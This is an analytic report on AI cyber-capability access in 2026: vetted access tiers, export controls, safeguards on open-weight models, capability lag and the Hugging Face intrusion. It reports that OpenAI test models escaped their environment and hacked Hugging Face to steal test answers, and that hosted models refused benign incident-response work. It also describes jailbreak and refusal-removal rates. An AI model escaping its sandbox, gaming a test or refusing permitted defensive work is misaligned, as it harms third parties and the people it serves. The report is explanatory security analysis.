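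A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. It has kept this split in the current versions. Because both are the same model, a serious jailbreak of Fable could give an attacker the skills that Anthropic reserves for Mythos users. OpenAI partly avoids this problem by training Red as a separate model, so a user who gets past the general model's safeguards does not gain Red's extra cyber training.

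Both companies also let defenders benefit from a restricted model without using it directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from letting users steer the model. Since August, business customers have been able to use Claude Security to scan their code with Mythos. They receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes but cannot ask Mythos for an exploit. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains that approved security companies, such as CrowdStrike and Accenture, can use the company's cyber models on their customers' behalf. These arrangements help many organisations that would never pass the vetting themselves, but only with the tasks that the product or the security company offers.

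In October Anthropic opened applications for three levels of access through its Cyber Verification Program. All three include Mythos, and existing Glasswing members move to the highest.

| Anthropic's tier | Intended work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
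| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand |
| Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None; the US government takes part in the review |

Some uses, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, remain forbidden at every level.

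In May, CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* described OpenAI's programme as more open than Anthropic's. That has since partly reversed for individuals. A volunteer who maintains an open-source project can now use a passport and a paid account to apply for Defense Access to Anthropic's newest Mythos model, while OpenAI offers the same person looser safeguards only on older models. These differences in the rules don't show which company blocks legitimate work less often in practice.

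### Who is left out

Few membership figures are available. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported about 200 firms in Glasswing in June. CyberScoop reported in May that OpenAI's programme had grown to thousands of individuals and organisations. Both figures predate the current tiers. Even thousands would be a small fraction of professional defenders, though many defenders may not need looser safeguards.

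ORF Middle East, a think tank, objects that no one compiling a list of approved organisations can predict who will be attacked next. It cites Hugging Face, which was neither a designated cyber defender nor an operator of critical infrastructure, and so had no access to Mythos when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July. OpenAI has since invited Hugging Face into its own programme, but that does not help the next victim. Open applications partly answer the objection, because organisations no longer have to wait for Anthropic to choose them. However, they still have to apply before they need access. A two-day wait matters much more to a team with an intruder in its network than to one planning next month's tests.

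Small firms face more paperwork for the higher tiers. A security testing company can qualify for Red Team Access with one recognised credential, such as a recent credit for discovering a publicly recorded flaw. Without one, it must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with professional certificates, and provide public information about its services and evidence of recent work. All applicants must also attest to controls such as background checks and organisation-owned devices. A new company with one good tester could fail these requirements even if it posed no danger. Testing a client's systems requires another approval, which takes about a week.

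Volunteer maintainers can now apply for Defense Access as individuals, but they still need time to use it and, beyond light use, money to pay for it. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source projects, and OpenAI had provided free security scanning to over 1,000 projects by April. Such help may be worth more to volunteers than permission to write exploits, because it reduces their work.

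Foreign organisations have less control over whether they qualify. Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment, including the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It can therefore refuse an honest company because of its government or clients. ORF Middle East says that most developing countries had no route into Glasswing, so a hospital in Nairobi or Jakarta would have to rely on publicly available tools. Such a hospital can apply to the October programme, but Anthropic may not accept it.

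### If someone steals an approved account

Vetting establishes who opened an account, but a thief can take it over later and gain its looser safeguards and the owner's good reputation. If the owner often asks for exploits, the thief's requests for them won't look unusual.

Attackers often steal accounts by phishing, using a fake login page to collect the user's password and any one-time code. Hardware security keys prevent this because they respond only to the genuine site. Anthropic requires phishing-resistant logins for its two higher tiers and will extend the rule to Defense Access on 15 December 2026.

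API keys are another weak point. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request, and anyone who copies it can send requests too. For Defense Access, Anthropic makes these keys expire within seven days and will stop accepting them on 15 December. OpenAI accepts API requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from internet addresses on an approved list, so a stolen key alone would not give access.

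These measures give less protection against malware on an approved user's computer, which could send requests after the user has logged in, and they do not stop a dishonest employee. Requiring managed devices, background checks and a limited number of users reduces these risks, mostly in the higher tiers. On Anthropic's Team plans, by contrast, Defense Access covers everyone in the organisation, so a thief could get it through any member's account.

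The last defence is to notice misuse and cut off access. Anthropic therefore requires members to let it retain their data, with exceptions for some organisations, and OpenAI does not automatically exempt approved users from data storage.

### The US restriction of June 2026

A government can also cut off defenders whom the provider has approved. The US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reached Anthropic on 12 June and took effect immediately. It barred foreign nationals from access, even those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic wrote that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

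Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. It also warns that companies might have to check their internal software, because automatically passing a foreign employee's request to one of the models could count as an export.

When Anthropic switched off its two newest models, even the organisations it had approved to use Mythos 5 lost access. Defenders could still use its older models, including Opus 4.8.

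Access returned in stages:

- **26 June:** Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter that Wingrove and Metz describe. The restriction on Fable 5 remained.
- **30 June:** The government lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, and it was still working with the government to extend access to its other American and foreign partners.
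- **1 July:** Fable 5 became available again worldwide, 19 days after the order.

The order also affected a competitor, OpenAI, which agreed to a government request to release GPT-5.6 first to partners the government had approved, and more widely in the following weeks. The US government therefore briefly helped decide which defenders could use the newest models from both companies.

The government had some reason to worry about jailbreaks of a model with the same cyber skills as Mythos, even though Anthropic found that the jailbreak that prompted the order added almost no danger. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent legal process based on technical evidence. It argued that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases, because no provider can prevent every such jailbreak.

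The episode shows that defenders can lose hosted access through no fault of their own. A security team that had built its work around Fable 5 lost access to the model on a Friday evening without notice, while a team with a downloaded open-weight model could have kept working. During the restriction, an anonymous security researcher said in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* that limits on American models could leave defenders less able to anticipate new threats as Chinese models improved. Neither that concern nor the published accounts of the suspension establish that any attack succeeded because of the suspension.

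## Incident responders blocked by hosted models

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The company's security team tried to investigate with hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked much of the work, so the team switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. This is the best-documented case of safeguards hindering a defender, though some commentators drew broader conclusions from it than it supports.

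### From detection to reconstruction

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew who the attacker was. The company's monitoring system uses a language model to separate real warning signs from daily noise, and a combination of these signs revealed the break-in. The agents had entered through the system that processes users' datasets, then collected credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, and spread to several internal groups of servers.

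The investigators had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. They wanted AI agents to analyze the entire log to reconstruct the order of events, identify the credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. They first used leading models through commercial APIs. The analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack material, including exploit code and traces of the channel the attacker used to control compromised machines, and the providers' safeguards blocked these requests.

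The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own infrastructure. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours rather than the days such work usually takes. That comparison is between working with AI and working without it, so it doesn't show whether switching from hosted models saved or lost time. Hugging Face doesn't say in the disclosure how much time the team lost to refusals.

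Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gave more detail on 27 July. Its summary, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents had encrypted some of the code they used, and GLM-5.2 helped the team decipher most of it. Most of the actions had failed, so the investigators had to find the ones that mattered among thousands of failed attempts.

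According to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), the later account identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". ORF Middle East therefore slightly overstates the refusals when it writes that the models refused to read the logs.

Besides the safeguards, the weekend may have slowed the response. About two-thirds of the actions took place on a Saturday and Sunday, according to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests this did not always happen before.

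### OpenAI's models as the attacker

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had attacked Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and switched off its filters to measure their full capabilities. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the test answers. Before the disclosure, Hugging Face had considered two other explanations, a jailbroken hosted model and an unrestricted open-weight one.

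OpenAI initially named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. A week later, it added that the unreleased model was an internal prototype it had never meant to release and had since deactivated. In its later technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to this prototype and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI was slow to notice that its models had attacked Hugging Face. On 27 June its staff linked suspicious activity to an earlier run of the same test and decided that the run could continue. They received new alerts on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion, and connected the alerts to it the next day. Hugging Face therefore did its first analysis without OpenAI's help.

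The technical report also describes a larger attack than the first disclosure did. The agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets, and they downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face had found that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed related to the test.

### Why filters struggle with incident response

An incident responder's request includes working code from a real attack, and a useful answer explains or decrypts that code. A filter that screens both requests and answers, as Fable 5's does, may therefore block the request or the answer.

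Fable's refusals at Hugging Face were probably mistakes, since Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 treat log analysis, incident response and the study of malware as benign. A more accurate filter could in principle let more incident response through, but attackers could exploit any exception for logs. For example, someone who had obtained another group's malware could paste it into a fake incident report and ask how it works or which traces would reveal it.

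Hugging Face met the refusals about two weeks after Anthropic had tightened Fable 5's filter under government pressure. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, complained that Fable 5 would not even proofread his article about the incident and passed him to a weaker model. The tighter filter may have made Hugging Face's problem worse, but it isn't clear that the original would have let its logs through. Anthropic passes blocked requests from Fable to an Opus model, but this probably would not have allowed the analysis either, since Opus also refused.

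Hugging Face grouped the attacker's actions into about 6,280 clusters, so a filter would have many chances to block something as an agent worked through them all. A filter is also most likely to block the passages that contain working exploits, and investigators need those passages to find out how the attacker got in and whether the hole is still open.

A responder also has little time to argue with a provider. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that during an active incident a team can't have its tools refuse to examine malicious code, or have its account flagged (*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, Forlini, 2026). Flagging is a realistic worry, because a responder who keeps rewording blocked requests full of exploit code behaves much like someone looking for a jailbreak.

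### Keeping stolen credentials private

Running GLM-5.2 locally also avoided sharing the stolen credentials referred to in the log with a model provider. According to OpenAI's report, the agents had taken credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud services, code repositories and messaging platform. Anyone who obtains such credentials may be able to use them until the company replaces them. Sending them to a hosted model puts another copy on the provider's servers, and Anthropic keeps traffic on its most capable models for 30 days. A team could remove the credentials first, but Hugging Face needed AI partly to find out which ones the attacker had touched.

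Hugging Face wrote that no attacker data or credentials left its environment. This presumably refers only to the analysis with GLM-5.2, because a request that a provider blocks has already reached the provider. A company might prefer a local model for this work to keep such data in-house, even if it had vetted access and no hosted model blocked its requests.

### Whether vetted access would have helped

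Hugging Face apparently had no vetted access to OpenAI's models during the attack. OpenAI added the company to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme only afterwards, and encouraged other defenders to apply at the same time. Hugging Face could probably have joined earlier, because OpenAI had begun expanding the programme in April. Hugging Face also had no access to Anthropic's Mythos, and Anthropic did not open applications for that model until October.

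OpenAI had published no refusal rates for approved users, so it is unclear how much its programme would have helped. Willison guessed that OpenAI was among the providers that had refused, and found it infuriating that Hugging Face could not get help from OpenAI's models against an attack by one of them. However, the models Hugging Face later named were both Anthropic's.

Defenders can also lose vetted access through a provider's mistake. According to an OpenAI help page, the company removed Daybreak Blue from some individual accounts after an error in its verification process. OpenAI apologised and invited the users to apply again, but did not guarantee they would regain access. A responder who lost access during an incident would have needed another model immediately.

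### How far the case generalises

Hugging Face was better placed than most victims to run a large open-weight model at short notice, because it works with such models every day and had the hardware and staff. Commenters on its disclosure disagreed about the hardware a smaller team would need. One feared it would take a server with eight high-end accelerators, while another replied that four of Nvidia's small Spark computers would be enough. Even the cheaper option requires someone who can set up the model and organise the analysis while the company is dealing with an attack.

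The case provides little evidence about whether open-weight models help attackers. The attackers were closed models whose own developer had reduced their safeguards, and the only open-weight model known to be involved helped the defender. ORF Middle East is right that the defenders were worse equipped in this incident, at least in the sense that safeguards hindered only them. But this happened because one company had switched off its filters for a test while another company's safeguards blocked the investigation, not because a criminal had sought out a less restricted model.

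OpenAI says the filters it uses for customers would have flagged the dangerous answers in this test. It checked this only afterwards and has an interest in the result, but the claim is plausible, since the filters exist to catch such answers. If OpenAI is right, such filters could have prevented the attack, even though similar ones obstructed the investigation.

Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". But David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar, argued that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. This case doesn't support that conclusion, because it concerned reading existing attack code, which a provider could allow while still blocking requests to write new exploits. Delangue argued that open-source models are the fastest way to give every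 defender the capabilities that attackers have, a view that also suits his business.

The incident also became part of the debate about Chinese AI. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reported fears that safeguards on American models could drive customers to Chinese rivals. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, argues that a US ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face with only the hosted models that had blocked its responders. This argument overlooks American open-weight models such as gpt-oss. Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't mention trying one, so it is unclear whether one would have been good enough.

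A breach at OpenCode, which makes an open-source tool for AI coding agents, is a less direct comparison. In October 2026 an intruder got into an old system behind OpenCode's Console service, which stores teams' API keys for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the breach affected 1.4% of Console users and may have exposed their keys. OpenCode linked it to a large-scale distillation attack, so the intruder may have wanted the keys to copy closed models at other people's expense.

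Poireault does not mention any model refusing to help OpenCode investigate, so his report doesn't show that other responders have had the same problem as Hugging Face. But the breach adds to the case for analysing such incidents locally, because the records may contain customers' keys as well as the company's own.

### What changed afterwards

OpenAI first dealt with the source of the attack. It stopped the test, shut down the prototype and tightened the controls on its research systems, accepting that this would slow its research.

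In August OpenAI introduced Daybreak Blue. This is the closest the company has come to solving Hugging Face's problem, because Blue removes the system-level filter, though not the refusal training. OpenAI had been widening access for defenders since February, so the incident may have hastened this change but probably did not cause it.

Anthropic's Defense Access, added in October, also covers incident response, but its two-day target for a decision is longer than Hugging Face's log analysis took.

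Hugging Face advises companies to choose a capable model that they can run on their own infrastructure, and to check it and have it ready before an incident. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) expanded this advice into a practical guide four days after the disclosure. A team that starts during an attack has to find hardware, download the weights and test whether the model can interpret its logs while the attacker may still be active. Keeping the model on machines separate from the main network is probably also wise. At Hugging Face, the agents had reached several groups of servers, and an attacker with that much access might be able to read or tamper with an analysis running on them.

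Attackers can download the same models. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) assessed GLM-5.2's successor for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They concluded that the model's weak safeguards significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, but acknowledged that defenders can benefit from those capabilities too.

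## What safeguards remain once weights are public

Most of a model's safeguards are not included when its weights are published, because they run on the developer's servers. ChinaTechNews reports that Z.ai described three protections for GLM-5.3: systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring can only cover people who use Z.ai's own service. The training is the only one of the three that remains in a downloaded copy, and whoever downloads it can undo that training.

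### Safeguards that need a server

The system-level filter is separate from the weights. A developer can publish a filter too, as Meta did with Llama Guard, and a company building a chatbot on an open-weight model may want to use one. But whoever runs the model decides whether the filter is on, and an attacker will leave it off.

Monitoring and bans stop working when people run a model privately, because their requests no longer reach the developer. On a hosted service, someone who keeps rewording a blocked request leaves a record and may lose the account. With a private copy, a failed attempt only uses up computing time. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that privately run AI agents could transform the criminal economy because they can help with many tasks. In one of Saxe's scenarios, attackers supervise teams of hacking agents that break into a network,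 keep their access and spread. The developer of a downloaded model would have none of the many chances a hosted provider has to notice such a campaign.

A developer that releases weights also loses the ability to repair a safeguard for everyone, because an attacker can keep using a version they have already downloaded. Safeguards on hosted models fail too, but the developer can update them for all users. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a universal jailbreak that the UK's AI Security Institute found for GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, although a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

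Refusal training makes an unmodified copy of GLM-5.3 decline some requests wherever it runs, but the copy's owner can remove the refusals without losing the model's other skills.

A good result against jailbreaks means less for an open-weight model than for a closed one. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, tested GLM-5.2 in July. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) rates the model's performance on safeguards and security as mixed. GLM-5.2 seemed more robust than other Chinese open-weight models against jailbreaks and against agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads. But NIST (2026), CAISI's parent agency, warned that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards however well it resists jailbreaks.

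### What a developer can do before publication

A developer that intends to publish weights has to do its safety work beforehand. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to resist tampering, find out how dangerous a hostile user could make it, or delay the release.

**Filtering training data** is meant to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, so that an attacker gains little by removing its refusals. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They filtered text about dual-use biology out of the training data and trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted as many as 10,000 training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights, while earlier methods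 had rarely withstood more than a few dozen. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities, but the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance through a search tool.

That is the best result for any of these methods, but it concerns biology, and data filtering will probably work less well in cyber security. Writing safe software requires understanding how software fails, so a developer can't remove that knowledge from a model without making it worse at ordinary coding. An attacker can also give the model the target program and the public description of its flaw, which is the kind of help that defeated filtering in the biology experiment.

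Models gain cyber skill from practice as well as from reading. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, and according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, it deliberately let the model practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model's ability to exploit flaws then improved more than Z.ai had intended. A cautious developer could leave out such exercises and would probably get a less dangerous model, but a user with the weights and enough money could add them later. Zhang notes that people who hold the weights can introduce harmful capabilities as well as remove safeguards.

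**Tamper-resistant training** aims to make refusals harder to remove. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues repeatedly simulated an attacker fine-tuning the model towards harmful behaviour, then adjusted the original weights to make the same attack less effective. The resulting safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) later found that modest changes to the attacker's set-up could defeat these defences. Durable safeguards are difficult to build because the developer has to prepare for every way of retraining the model, while an attacker can try many and needs only one that works. The developer also has to finish its defences before publication, whereas attackers can use methods invented afterwards.

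**Testing the model after adversarial training** can inform the decision to publish, but it doesn't protect anything by itself. OpenAI did this in 2025 before it released gpt-oss (Wallace et al., *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The researchers assumed that someone would remove the model's refusals, and they also trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For hacking, it practised on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a test system to find a hidden piece of text.

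Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its High threshold in both fields. The margin could be small. Zhang reports a difference of 1.2 percentage points on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting related to biological threats. OpenAI concluded that publication would increase the biological capabilities available from open-weight models only slightly, if at all, and it released the model.

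The study measured what a capable attacker could get out of the weights, which is more useful than testing whether the model refuses requests. However, its reassuring result depended on the models of 2025. OpenAI's rules require safeguards before it releases a model rated High, and server-side safeguards can't meet that requirement for a downloaded copy. An open-weight model that reached High after adversarial training would therefore be hard to release under the same rules. A developer can also test only the attacks it thinks of and can afford, so the result is a minimum estimate of what others could achieve.

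**Delaying the release** can help if the developer uses the time to fix problems that testers find, or if defenders use the model before the public release. The weights stay as dangerous as they were unless the developer changes them.

| Measure before publication | Evidence | Main weakness for cyber security |
|---|---|---|
| Filter the training data | Resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining in biology | Overlaps with ordinary coding, and users can supply the missing information |
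| Train for tamper resistance | Resisted hundreds of steps in the developers' own tests | Changes to the attack can defeat it |
| Test after adversarial training | Supported OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in 2025 | Adds no protection, and later attacks may do better |
| Delay the release | Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks | Access restrictions end on publication |

### What two weeks could achieve for GLM-5.3

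Z.ai used the last of these measures when it withheld GLM-5.3's weights from 14 to 28 August 2026. KrASIA reports that both verified users and the selected security partners could qualify for the model's most sensitive cyber functions under a "trusted access" programme.

Two weeks is enough time to run tests, collect partners' findings and add some refusal training, but far too little to retrain a large model on filtered data. A new base model would not have solved the problem either, because anyone could already build a hacking model from the existing one. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights Z.ai had released on 16 June.

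Z.ai says it used the time for safety evaluation and hardening. It has described this work only in general terms, without giving refusal rates from before and after, so it's unclear how much the published model differed from the one announced two weeks earlier. The company also announced roughly how long the delay would last before it had finished the tests. It could presumably have extended the delay if the results had been alarming, but a planned date suggests that the tests were mainly meant to improve the release rather than to decide whether to release the model. By contrast, Anthropic announced no end date for its November 2026 pause.

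The delay may not have covered the whole model family. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the main model's weights were still due, but that Z.ai had released the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version, under a permissive licence. Anthropic's researchers later used Flash to turn a known Chrome flaw into a working chain of exploits, with about 20 minutes of human attention.

The security partners benefited most clearly, because they could search their own software while outsiders still lacked the full model's weights. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged at the launch that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

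### Anthropic's tests of the published model

A month after GLM-5.3's publication, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic tested its safeguards. Their simulated attackers got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models.

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested three ways of getting around GLM-5.3's refusals, with 50 attempts each, in a simulation where the model could do no real damage. The model complied in 64%, 92% and 100% of attempts.

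Only the approach that succeeded 64% of the time against the open-weight model could also be tried on Claude, which refused every time. This suggests that Claude resists that approach better, but it doesn't show that Claude's refusal training is better, because the Claude models also had Anthropic's other safeguards around them. The other two approaches, which succeeded 92% and 100% of the time, need a kind of control that Anthropic's API doesn't give its users. Those results show what an attacker gains from holding the weights. Any developer that published a model's weights would face the same problem, including Anthropic.

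A safeguard that attacks bypass 64% of the time gives little protection when an attacker can run the model privately. If each attempt had an independent 64% chance of success, an attacker who tried three times would succeed at least once 95% of the time. Real attempts are probably not independent, since a request that fails once may keep failing. But the attacker can change the request and try again without anyone noticing, whereas the provider of a hosted model can see the attempts and close the account.

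Anthropic also measured the cost of permanently removing the refusals. It used about 2,200 hours of accelerator time, worth roughly $4,400, and estimated that an experienced team would need about $1,200. The original model refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests, while the altered one refused 2% to 12% and did no worse on science questions. Others posted modified versions of GLM-5.3 online within days of its release.

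Anthropic wrote that Z.ai had released the model "without meaningful safeguards", while Z.ai says it spent two weeks strengthening the safeguards. Vonk thinks both can be true, and these figures support that. The model refuses over 90% of clearly harmful requests, so it has had real refusal training, but someone with a few thousand dollars can remove that training.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells access to closed models, and GLM-5.3 is a cheaper competitor that customers can run without paying Anthropic. OpenAI has a similar interest, and its president, Greg Brockman, warned after the launch that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Some supporters of open models have commercial interests too. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) describes a public dispute between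 Anthropic's chief executive and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wants more open American models and whose company sells the chips that run them.

Anyone with the hardware can check the GLM-5.3 results by downloading the model and repeating the tests. Vonk, who usually argues for running models locally, accepts the figures but warns against treating them as proof that closed models are better. Outsiders can check the Claude results less fully because they have to use Anthropic's servers and follow its rules.

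### How CAISI's assessment compares

CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, 12 days before Anthropic's. It called the model "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date", but placed it about four months behind the best American models on a combined measure. CAISI has no model to sell, although it is part of the US government, which is competing with China over AI.

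These findings support Anthropic's view that the model is capable enough for its safeguards to matter. They do not confirm the bypass rates, because they concern what the model can do, not how often it refuses. CAISI's July warning about self-hosted models supports the general claim that someone who holds the weights can get around the safeguards.

CAISI also tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, which is a sensible way to compare capability but doesn't reflect what most people can use. When NIST tested Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, it noted that the public versions of the closed models have their system-level safeguards on. An attacker without vetted access may therefore get more help from GLM-5.3 than from a closed model that scores higher.

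Neither assessment shows how much harm followed. Lambert pointed out on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. This is only weak evidence against the most alarming predictions, because the weights had been public for less than six weeks and the developer has no records of what people do with copies they run privately. Investigators may also find traces of an AI-assisted attack without being able to tell which model the attacker used.

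### Whether removable safeguards deter casual misuse

Supporters of refusal training in open-weight models reply that a safeguard can be useful even if a determined attacker can remove it. Someone who asks an unmodified copy of GLM-5.3 to attack a hospital will probably get a refusal, and may not care enough to look for a way around it. On this view, Anthropic's tests simulated the wrong group, attackers who had already decided to bypass the safeguards.

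The reply is right about some people, but the effort it relies on may be small. If one team spent $4,400 removing the refusals and 1,000 people downloaded its copy, the cost would be $4.40 per person. The approach that worked 64% of the time did not require a modified copy.

Hardware is a bigger obstacle for now. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters and needs data-centre equipment, which a casual attacker would have to rent and set up. But this hardware requirement weakens the case for refusal training in the largest models, because anyone able to run one privately can probably also find a modified version. The refusals matter more for people who use GLM-5.3 through a commercial host, though those people may also face the host's filters. They should matter most in small models that run on an ordinary computer, where hardware is not an obstacle.

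Even there, the deterrent may weaken over time. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that security researchers worry advanced hacking capabilities are becoming much cheaper and easier to get. If ready-made criminal tools include a modified model, their users will never see a refusal.

Some built-in protections should last better because the person running the model wants them. A company that uses an open-weight model as an agent has no reason to remove its resistance to hijacking or its tendency to stop before deleting files or attacking another system by mistake. Publishing the weights doesn't weaken these protections for honest users. If refusals get in the way of a security team's work, the team can remove them from its own copy as easily as an attacker can.

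## How far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber capability

Removing an open-weight model's refusals gives an attacker only the skills the model already has. How much this matters depends on how well the model can hack and how long the best closed models stay ahead of it. This capability lag is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs as well. In most measurements from 2026, the lag for cyber security is four to seven months.

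### How evaluators calculate the lag

The basic method is to give several models the same tasks, find the closed model that scores about as well as the best open-weight one, and count the months between their releases. Scores rarely match exactly, so the evaluator has to choose a comparison. scaling01 describes three options in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Using the next better closed model makes the lag look too short, while using the next weaker one makes it look too long. The third option is to fit a smooth curve to each group's scores over time and measure the distance between the curves. scaling01 prefers this, but the result depends on the type of curve, and a smooth curve hides sudden jumps.

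The estimated lag also depends on which dates are compared. The research group Epoch AI combines several cyber tests into one index, on which GLM-5.3 scores 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place this between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a lag that matches the time from March or April to October, when Epoch published the estimate. But Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 in August, only four to five months after the two GPT releases. Epoch's figure apparently measures how long before October closed models had reached the level of the best open-weight model, so it would keep growing until a better open-weight model came out.

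CAISI also combines many tests, using a method inspired by item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who sat different papers. The method estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. In its simplest form, a model of ability *a* solves a task of difficulty *d* with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*d* − *a*)/400)).

On this scale, an extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. A model that solves a task half the time would solve it 91% of the time with 400 more points. The method lets CAISI compare models that did not take all the same tests, but a score based on few tasks is uncertain. CAISI had results from only one benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for Kimi K3, and Mantell and Stewart warn that some of Epoch's scores also rest on few tests.

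### The UK study of July 2026

In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public analysis of the lag. It covers two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V4-Pro in April.

One part of the study used 70 narrow tasks, such as exploiting a flaw, attacking a website or working out what a compiled program does. AISI sorted them by the experience a person would need: 18 for people with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models from four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The comparison is weakest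 at the expert level, which matters most for serious attacks, because it had only eight tasks.

The other part tested whether a model could carry out a long attack without help. In a simulated company network called The Last Ones, the attacker must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best at hacking when it came out. AISI's headline figure of four to seven months therefore understates V4-Pro's lag on this test.

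AISI measured a lag of six to ten months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The lag seems to have shrunk since then, although the July figure is based on two models.

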